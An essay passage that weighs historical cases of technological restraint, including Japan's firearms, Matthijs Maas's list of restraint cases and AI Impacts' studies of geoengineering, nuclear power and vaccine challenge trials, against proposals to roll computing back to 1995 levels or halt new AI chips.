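Historians of Japan, including Conrad Totman and David Howell, have disputed his account. Lords still kept guns in their armouries, and the government required them to supply gunners in wartime. Farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from wild boar and deer. Demand fell largely because the civil wars had ended, and Japan had little fighting for two centuries after the government crushed a rebellion in 1638.

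If the historians are right, Japan limited its guns and largely stopped improving them, so it would be a better precedent for halting a technology than for rolling it back. Japan also had one central government and very little contact with possible enemies. Once foreign warships threatened it, Japan began buying and making modern weapons within a few years.

### Two searches for examples of restraint

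In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, then an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms among his examples without mentioning the dispute. The essay comes from a larger project. In forum comments, Maas describes a preliminary list of about 160 cases in which people delayed, avoided or abandoned a technology. He subjectively rated the cases for how strong the restraint was and how well it might carry over to AGI, and said many needed much more study.

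Maas concludes that restraint is more common than people think, because they forget the weapons that countries never built. One was a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Countries also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. In some cases, leaders held back because of risks, treaties or public pressure.

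But Maas was looking for examples of restraint, so his list cannot show how often it succeeds. Few of the technologies on it had been widely used, and some cases had little to do with danger. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas says American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries must also have mattered.

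Maas is cautious about applying these cases to AI. Restraint was easier when a project belonged to a single institution, would take many years to pay off and earned nothing in the meantime. AI companies already earn money from their models, and several of them are competing with each other.

The research group AI Impacts used a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looked for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related work, then chose promising ones to study. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the results for three.

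| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in total | Ethics boards get more blame for harm than for delay |

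AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from these cases that social disapproval can stop a very valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support it. Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its improvement. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition interrupted this trend from about 1970. A halt on AI chips might similarly deprive chipmakers of the experience they need to make better ones.

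The main weakness, as AI Impacts admits, is that the decision-makers might not have gained much of this value. Faster vaccine tests would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether the vaccine makers would have earned much more. AI companies, by contrast, clearly expect to profit. AI Impacts also points out that stopping most nuclear plants prevents most of the danger from them, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world.

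The group lists CFCs and various weapons as plausible cases but had not investigated them. Its closest case to a rollback is nuclear power. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Both had other power stations and could import electricity from neighbours, including France, which kept its reactors. If the whole world gave up modern computers, no country could import the missing computing power from a neighbour.

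### How computing compares

The next table shows whether these precedents support a return to 1995 computing levels and a halt on new AI chips. "For" means the past cases suggest countries could adopt the limit and keep it.

| | Return to 1995 | Halt on new AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Strongly against | Weakly against |
| Availability of substitutes | Against | Mixed |
| Number of producers | Against | For |
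| Ease of detection | Strongly against | For |
| Military value | Strongly against | Against |

People have found it easiest to give up things they did not need. Few ever wanted to clone a child, and a family with a CFC-free refrigerator lost almost nothing. Returning computing to its 1995 level could cost the United States about $5 trillion a year, and nearly everyone would notice the change. The societies that AI Impacts studied may have forgone as much, but mostly in benefits they had never had. Halting new AI chips would also mostly take away future benefits, although investors who had paid for those benefits would object.

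Under a rollback, the only substitute for a modern computer would be an old one. After a halt, most users would not need a substitute at first, because existing chips could keep running today's AI, but companies trying to build smarter models would have no substitute.

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so persuading one company made a large difference. Production of leading AI chips is even more concentrated. But a rollback would also have to stop the many makers of 1995-level chips from making faster ones.

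Nuclear treaties have relied heavily on counting missiles, bombers and submarines, which are much easier to see than warheads. Satellites can also watch advanced chip factories because they are large, but they can't see a phone in a drawer. Nor does a phone release a gas that scientists can measure on another continent.

Military value may be the hardest obstacle. CFCs had very little military value, but Soviet leaders wanted germ weapons enough to break a treaty they had just signed. Modern armed forces use computers in almost everything, from radios to missiles, so a rollback would require them to give up much more than any arms treaty has. A halt on new AI chips would let them keep the computers they have, just as the nuclear treaties let the United States and Russia keep thousands of warheads.
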